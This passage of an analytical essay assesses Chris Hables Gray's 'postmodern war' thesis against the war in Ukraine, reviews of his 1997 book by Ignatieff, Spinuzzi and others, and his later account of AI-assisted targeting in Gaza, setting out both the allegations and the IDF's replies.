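The sociologist Martin Shaw goes further, describing recent war on his page *war and militarism* as a "degenerate" form of total war in which genocide has become more prominent. His view shows that the idea of total war is ambiguous, because it combines mobilising one's own society with attacking the enemy's. Militias in Bosnia attacked the enemy's society without mobilising much of their own. Gray's claim holds up best if limited to wars between great powers that can destroy each other.

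### Ukraine as the hard case

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 surprised many people who thought that large wars between regular armies were over. Freedman (2023), in *Humanitarian Challenges of Great Power Conflict*, writes that until then there was little evidence of what a conventional war between peers might look like. Porter (2023), in *Out of the Shadows*, argues that the invasion showed the limits of the view, orthodox for twenty years, that future war would be ambiguous and "hybrid". Some of the same criticism applies to Gray's picture of proxies and low-intensity conflict, although he allowed for exceptions.

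Writers disagree about whether the war in Ukraine is a total war. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023) calls it the clearest contemporary instance, because total war erases the line between combatants and civilians both physically and online. It cites the role of private companies such as Microsoft, which identified malware before the invasion and then worked closely with the Ukrainian government. Lawrence (2024), in *The Russo-Ukrainian War is still a limited war*, classes it as a limited war like Korea, where two to three million people died, and Vietnam. He adds that for Ukraine it is also a war of national survival.

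The first test is too loose, since most guerrilla wars blur the line between fighters and civilians. Lawrence's examples show another problem, since Korea was a limited war for Americans but much closer to total war for Koreans. András Rácz finds a similar difference in the current war in Ukraine, where Ukraine is mobilising every possible resource while Russia tries to minimise the effects on its own society. But Jacobin's *Ukraine, a Late-Capitalist War Effort* (2024) reports that the Ukrainian state had not resorted to widespread nationalisation or labour conscription, and relied heavily on markets and donations. Neither country's war therefore fits the full definition, even though Russia has attacked the power stations that keep Ukrainian civilians warm.

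In keeping the war in Ukraine limited, Russia and NATO have behaved almost exactly as Gray says nuclear powers do. Singh (2025) argues that Russia deliberately restricted the war's scope and intensity, partly to warn NATO countries against interfering. NATO governments sent weapons but kept their troops out, and President Biden said in March 2022 that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war.

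Russia's restraint is harder to interpret, and fear of nuclear war explains it less well than it explains NATO's conduct. The Kyiv Independent points out that Russia and Ukraine have too few long-range weapons, and face too much air defence, to do all the damage they might want behind each other's front lines. It also quotes Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, who says that such a war becomes more total the longer it lasts. The Critic notes that outsiders still do not know exactly why Moscow did not use nuclear weapons when Ukraine counter-attacked in autumn 2022.

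Ritchie (2022) writes that the threats created fear of nuclear war in Europe for the first time in decades. They also made Western governments cautious about which weapons to send.

In Re: Russia's summary, the American strategist Mara Karlin concludes that an eighty-year era of limited wars has ended. She seems right that states will now risk fighting on a larger scale, but so far she is wrong about war between nuclear powers, which has stayed limited.

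Kaldor's argument applies to Ukraine in a way that Gray's does not. She holds that all types of weapons have become so lethal or accurate that decisive military victory is increasingly difficult, which applies even to armies without nuclear weapons. The fighting in Ukraine fits her claim. In 2025 Russia gained less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory and lost over 416,000 troops, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's War on Ukraine Isn't at a Stalemate. That Encourages Escalation* (2026). The U.S. Army War College's *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine* explains that Moscow kept attacking without counting on a breakthrough because it was fighting a war of endurance.

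But Kaldor also wrote of "the impossibility of wars of the modern type", meaning wars between states, fought by armed forces for state interests. Russia and Ukraine have fought such a war for years. Decisive victories also still happen. In September 2023, Azerbaijan took what remained of Nagorno-Karabakh from its Armenian defenders in about a day. Like Gray, Kaldor showed that a kind of war was no longer worth fighting, but called it impossible.

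### Simulation or genocide

Gray thinks this situation cannot last. Either people will let simulation replace war, or war will end in genocide. He considers general disarmament even less likely than apocalypse. He thinks a limited nuclear war or a biological attack that killed millions might shock governments into change. Otherwise, he expects continual smaller horrors and, at best, gradual reform.

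The Cold War suggests what war by simulation might look like. Kaldor describes how planners on both sides kept modern war alive in the imagination by designing weapons and scenarios for battles they never fought. Simulation spared the great powers, but by her count, real wars elsewhere still killed some five million people every decade.

Gray's own examples also cast doubt on whether simulations could settle disputes between governments. In 2022 he recalled that Japan's attack on the United States and Hitler's offensive in the Ardennes had both failed in war games, but the attackers went ahead anyway. When a Marine general defeated the American invasion of Iraq in a game, the rules and the result were both changed. A simulation can settle a dispute only if the loser accepts the outcome, and governments willing to do that could probably have negotiated.

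Nobody has to change their mind for the genocidal future to happen. Kling (2021), in *Not Even Close to a (Fair) Fight*, has a similar fear for a different reason. She argues that a war requires two sides that can or will fight back to some recognisable degree, so if one side's technology becomes overwhelming, the result is slaughter rather than war. Gray worries mainly about weapons that both sides have, but Kling's argument also covers the defenceless states that his leaves out.

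Gray bases his proposals for peace on the view that war is a human institution and not naturally inevitable. He points out that most people have never fought in a war. According to his publisher's description, he looks to peace activists and socially responsible scientists to counter the military's dangerous assumptions. He also hopes soldiers will help, and in 1994 he cited retired commanders, including Dwight Eisenhower and Omar Bradley, among those who thought war had stopped making sense. He wants these groups to use both protest and argument to change how other people think and talk about war. In 1998 he criticized activists who thought a few virtual sit-ins had made peace inevitable.

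Gray reasons that weapons begin in the imagination. The physicist Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, *The World Set Free*, before he worked out the principles of a nuclear chain reaction. Gray thinks that if stories can help people build a bomb, they can also help people imagine peace. The parallel is loose, because peace needs the consent of rivals, while Szilard's idea only had to be physically possible.

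Changes in language have sometimes accompanied changes in policy. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and two years later they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in repeating that declaration in January 2022, seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

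## Reviews, citations and Gray's later use of the idea

Gray's earliest reviewer most disliked his hope that people could change war by changing how they talk about it. In an unsigned review on 31 March 1997 in *Publishers Weekly*, the American book trade's magazine, the reviewer took Gray to be saying that people can "deconstruct" war by restructuring the discourse around it, and thought this invited dismissal as "give peace a chance" in contemporary language. The comparison is unkind but reasonable. Pete Seeger led a huge crowd in Washington in singing "Give Peace a Chance" in November 1969, and American troops stayed in Vietnam for more than three years afterwards.

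The same reviewer thought Gray most effective on how the American military's ideas about planning and management developed after the Second World War, and found his account of people's emotional ties to technoscience provocative. But the reviewer expected the prose to be too difficult for almost anyone without a good command of "cyber-age and deconstructionist vocabularies". A 1998 notice on Mediamatic's website, which reads like publisher's copy, describes the book as being for a broad popular audience as well as for intellectuals, though its writer conceded that the book was "sometimes rambling".

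*Publishers Weekly* also highlighted a less familiar part of Gray's argument. In the reviewer's reading, technophilia eventually blurs the distinction between total and limited war, so that governments treat dissent at home and enemies abroad in essentially the same way. This helps explain how Gray can say both that total war is over and that war is everywhere.

### Ignatieff's two kinds of postmodern war

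The most prominent reviewer was Michael Ignatieff, a historian and journalist who later led Canada's Liberal Party. His essay *The Gods of War* (1997), in The New York Review of Books, also covers Barbara Ehrenreich's *Blood Rites*, on the religious feelings that war arouses, and Philippe Delmas's *The Rosy Future of War*, on the breakdown of international order. Gray's book gets the least attention of the three. Ignatieff calls it "confused but information-packed" and doesn't explain why he finds it confused.

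He does find the book's central term useful. He writes that postmodern war has at least two aspects, one "primordial and low-tech", like the machetes of the Rwandan killers, and the other "sleekly high-tech", like the cruise missiles of the Gulf War. In Afghanistan and parts of Africa, war is a way of life, and half-trained adolescents fight with junk weapons. The rich countries have given up mass conscription and are handing war over to technicians, who seem to be handing it over to machines.

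This contrast allows for the wars that Gray's five features describe badly, but "primordial" is the wrong word for Rwanda. The organisers of the 1994 genocide used identity cards, roadblocks and lists of names, and a radio station broadcast where the killers could find people. This heavy reliance on information supports Gray's thesis better than the cruise missiles do.

Ignatieff is less reliable on what Gray thought. He writes that, for Gray, the chief aim of postmodern war is no longer to kill people but to blind and disable the enemy's computerised command systems. That is close to Arquilla and Ronfeldt's cyberwar doctrine, which Gray criticised. Ignatieff also believed that war was vanishing from the consciousness of the developed world, whereas Gray saw it in advertising, elections and ideas about masculinity. Ignatieff regretted rich societies' reluctance to intervene in ethnic civil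 wars and worried that they were losing the capacity to do good because they would no longer risk "the moral danger of doing evil". Gray, by contrast, was suspicious of governments that fight in the name of peace.

Francis Beer, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, reviewed "Postmodern War" in the American Political Science Review in 1997. The science fiction critic Thomas Easton also reviewed it that year, in another publication. The summer 1998 issue of the Naval War College Review lists a review by David Smith titled "Postmodern War", most likely of Gray's book.

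### Spinuzzi's list of errors

Spinuzzi gave the harshest assessment in 2010. Gray had signed his preface "Love and Rage", and Spinuzzi thought the rage had made Gray careless. He gave four examples, some of them weaker than they look, and was reluctant to take many of the book's assertions at face value.

The first is that Gray confused netwar with network-centric warfare. He can hardly have mixed up the names, since the head of the US Navy used the phrase "network-centric warfare" in a speech in April 1997, about three weeks after *Publishers Weekly* had reviewed the book. Gray could still have described netwar as a way of fighting with linked computers, but Arquilla and Ronfeldt do not seem to have felt badly misread. They later counted him among the writers who had used their concept to discuss the mostly non-military end of conflict, where they had put it themselves.

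Spinuzzi's second example is the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whom Gray criticised for claiming that nonhumans should have rights as humans do. Spinuzzi has a point here, because Latour proposed a "parliament of things" in which people would speak for objects such as the hole in the ozone layer. This would give nonhumans political representation, which is much less than equal rights.

Third, Gray faulted researchers in artificial intelligence for failing to learn from the *Bhagavad Gita*, the Hindu scripture in which the warrior Arjuna hesitates before a battle. Spinuzzi objects that its central message is that Arjuna should put aside his conscience and slaughter his enemies "for the glory of Shiva". Spinuzzi names the wrong god. Krishna, an incarnation of Vishnu, advises Arjuna, and he tells him to do his duty without attachment to the results. The *Gita* is still an odd book for a critic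 of war to recommend, because Arjuna goes on to fight, although Gandhi read it as a case for non-violence.

The last example concerns Gray's claim that Americans label the enemy female and can think of their own weapons as male. Spinuzzi complains that Gray's proof is a quotation from the owner of the New England Patriots football team. This was probably Victor Kiam's February 1991 joke about Lisa Olson, a reporter whom some of his players had sexually harassed. Kiam said that she and the Iraqis had both seen Patriot missiles up close. The joke is decent evidence of how some Americans talked during the Gulf War, but we can learn little from it about how the armed forces think.

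Spinuzzi also thought parts of the book had become dated. Gray criticized the American military for marketing its news, and Spinuzzi responded that by 2010 controlling information in wartime had consequences well beyond the United States. This extends Gray's point more than it refutes it.

He was warmer about the five features, which he thought agreed with later work on "fourth-generation warfare". Writers on that subject hold that states are losing their monopoly on war, and that weaker opponents now attack a government's political will instead of its army. He also thought the book could be discussed alongside Philip Bobbitt's *The Shield of Achilles*, which treats the conflicts from 1914 to 1990 as a single "Long War" over what kind of state would prevail. The two books would be hard to reconcile, because if the Cold War was the last stage of a struggle that began in 1914, then 1945, Gray's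 main dividing line, marks a change of method in the middle of a war and loses much of its importance.

### What scholars have taken from the book

Antoine Bousquet draws substantially on Gray in his doctoral thesis, *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2007). He argues that Western armies have modelled themselves on the leading science and machine of their time. Frederick the Great drilled his Prussians to move like clockwork. Industrial armies channelled energy into battle as an engine does. Cold War planners imagined the military as a computer that corrected its own errors through feedback. More recent theorists have modelled it on the network and borrowed from the sciences of chaos and complexity.

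Bousquet is mainly interested in how armies deal with uncertainty. Some commanders try to eliminate it by collecting enough data, and tend to centralise control. Others accept it and give more freedom to the units on the spot. He groups *Postmodern War* with two other critical studies of American technological warfare, Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* and James Gibson's *The Perfect War*, as attacks on the first approach, and says he has taken up much of their critique. But he complains that such works pay far less attention to the second approach, which could leave readers believing that science in war always means control from the top.

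The criticism applies to Gray's 1998 essay too. Gray wrote that military doctrine almost entirely ignored what scientists had learned about complex systems. Yet by Bousquet's account, the Pentagon adopted network-centric warfare in the late 1990s, a doctrine much of which drew on theories of complexity and self-organisation. Its supporters imagined units that would coordinate among themselves and swarm round an enemy. It is much less certain that generals with a live view of every unit would let those units act on their own. Bousquet asks how far the new doctrine broke with the Cold War habit of central control.

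Bousquet also borrows Gray's account of how modern war began. Gray identified three trends that emerged in the sixteenth century: people applied reason to war in place of tradition, states built administrative bureaucracies, and armies made systematic use of science and technology. Bousquet finds these distinctions useful but thinks the trends are closely interwoven, because the drive to rationalise underlies both the bureaucracies and the science.

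He is one of Gray's more careful readers and adopts much of Gray's history and criticism, but not the word "postmodern". He defines modernity in a footnote as the era in which societies widely apply technoscientific rationality to their own organisation, and he thinks nothing has superseded it. He allows that other definitions may be just as proper. On his definition, the computerised forces that Gray describes are still modern, which is close to Hammond's objection.

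Hammond kept the label but changed its meaning. Hill (2010), reviewing Hammond's book, explains that it starts from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's description of postmodern war as "the absence of politics pursued by other means". Gray thinks almost the reverse, that only politics can win a war. The two views are compatible if governments go to war without a clear political purpose and then fail because they lack one.

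The idea has become more general in teaching. Lecture notes from a 2004 anthropology course at MIT put Gray first in a list of theorists of "postmodern war", followed by Baudrillard, Virilio and Ignatieff. The features their accounts supposedly share include the importance of information, the blurring of soldiers and civilians, war as a media spectacle, confusion between the real and the virtual, and a sense of absurdity. Only the first is distinctively close to Gray's thesis. The notes omit his points about peace as a justification, forbidden targets and political victory.

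The notes also date the start of postmodern war to some point between the Second World War and Vietnam, but attribute it partly to cruise missiles, satellite navigation and drones, most of which came into wide use much later. Gray's own account does not have this problem.

*Postmodern War* also appears in the bibliographies of academic articles on subjects as far apart as Cold War computing and Clausewitz. These entries show that the scholars knew of the book, but not that they argued with it as Bousquet and Hammond did.

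### Gaza

Gray has since applied the idea to the war in Gaza. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Israel's military response had killed more than 67,000 people in Gaza, according to the territory's health ministry. In February 2024 Gray announced on Daily Kos, an American political website, that he had an article in the journal *Teknokultura* placing the war in what he calls the "Postmodern War system". His book *AI, Sacred Violence, and War* followed in 2025. Gray offered to give talks about it, with any fees going towards an Arabic translation, according to the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) *Book Announcement* (2025).

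In *Gaza and AI* (2024), a summary of the article, Gray traces Israeli policy back to the expropriations organised by colonial powers, but says its immediate causes are a political turn to "Biblical Jewish fundamentalism" and an irrational enthusiasm for military technology, especially AI. He says the policy's goals come from the fundamentalism and rest on ancient religious entitlements, while the belief that the army can achieve them comes from the enthusiasm for technology. He argues that both have degraded the ethical code of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF).

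This doesn't explain why the war started when it did, because it leaves out the most obvious cause, the attack of 7 October. Gray is mainly explaining how Israel chose to fight. But Israel's government described its aims in terms of security: to destroy Hamas's military and governing capacity, recover the hostages and make sure that Gaza could not threaten Israel again. Some ministers spoke of a biblical right to the land. Gray has to show that such beliefs shaped the bombing, and that planners worried only about security would have acted differently.

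In the book, AI stands for "Algorithmic Intelligence". Gray discusses Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack; Lavender, which helps to identify suspected militants; and Where's Daddy, which alerts the military when a suspect goes home. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the IDF until January 2023, said its target-finding system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year that the military had found there before.

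Berliner Gazette's *Algorithmic Dehumanization* sets out the main allegations about Lavender. Lavender's operators knew that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong but checked only that the person was probably male. Early in the war, IDF guidelines accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas fighter and more than 100 for a senior one. These claims come largely from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. The officers also said that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 people, which at that error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes.

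The IDF denies that it uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It says that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that an attack would comply with international law, and that commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians case by case.

Both sides agree that a person approves each strike but disagree about how much the approval involves. Gray's idea of the cyborg soldier is useful because it treats the analyst and the software as one weapon system. Analysts make a great deal of difference to that system if they do the independent work that the IDF describes, but little if they have a few seconds and check only the target's sex.

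Beyond criticising the software, Gray accuses Israel of war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, in a strategy he calls "The Torture of Gaza" and describes as "approaching genocide". Israel rejects such charges and has contested the genocide case that South Africa brought against it at the International Court of Justice in December 2023.

#### Why Gray thinks victory is impossible

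Gray writes that postmodern war "precludes military victories". The argument rests on his older claim that wars can only be won politically. It cannot rest on nuclear weapons, because Hamas has none and Israel did not have to fear annihilation if it escalated. He writes that war today is about winning hearts and minds, "not body counts". An algorithm that finds more targets raises the body count, as American firepower did in Vietnam, and may turn the survivors against the side that uses it.

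Gray also thinks that some people profit from wars that nobody wins. He sees Palestine as a laboratory where the American and Israeli arms industries test products that they then market as proven in use. One of his examples is the Israeli spyware Pegasus, which governments have used against journalists and activists. This fits the point about dissent that *Publishers Weekly* found in the 1997 book. Another example, the Iron Dome missile defence system, fits less well in a book about technological illusions, because it has intercepted thousands of rockets and saved Israeli lives. But it has not ended the conflict, and Gray can fairly say that a weapon may work without bringing victory any closer.

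The journal published its referees' reports on the 2024 article as *Open Peer Review of article Vol.21 N.2*. One referee called the claim that the technology would not bring Israel victory "provocative", and wanted Gray to be more specific about how the military's data led to the AI's decisions. Bombers destroyed Hamburg and Tokyo without AI, so to show that technophilia made the war in Gaza worse, Gray needs evidence that the software changed whom the IDF attacked, or how often. Kochavi's figures suggest that it increased the number of targets. Another referee suggested a follow-up on the technology and rhetoric of Hamas, which also went to war citing a sacred claim to the land.

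Events since the book came out are broadly consistent with Gray's prediction. By the time the October 2025 ceasefire began, Israel had killed most of Hamas's leaders and destroyed much of its arsenal, but Hamas could still put armed men back on the streets in areas that Israeli troops left. The surviving hostages came home mostly through negotiated exchanges. Israel's supporters can reply that military pressure produced those negotiations, and that badly weakening Hamas is a partial success. Gray does not seem to have specified in advance how much success would count as a victory, so almost any result short of Hamas's disappearance could fit his thesis.

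For this reason the book applies the 1997 thesis more than it tests it. The war in Gaza fits the thesis only in part. Analysts worked with algorithms there, just as Gray predicted. But one of his five features was that many targets may not be attacked, and if his own account of homes and whole neighbourhoods in ruins is right, that restraint hardly held in Gaza.

A real test would have to include wars that governments won without winning hearts and minds. In 2009 Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force that had fought the state for a quarter of a century. A United Nations panel found credible allegations that as many as 40,000 civilians died in the last months. The Tigers have not fought again, though the government won over few Tamils.
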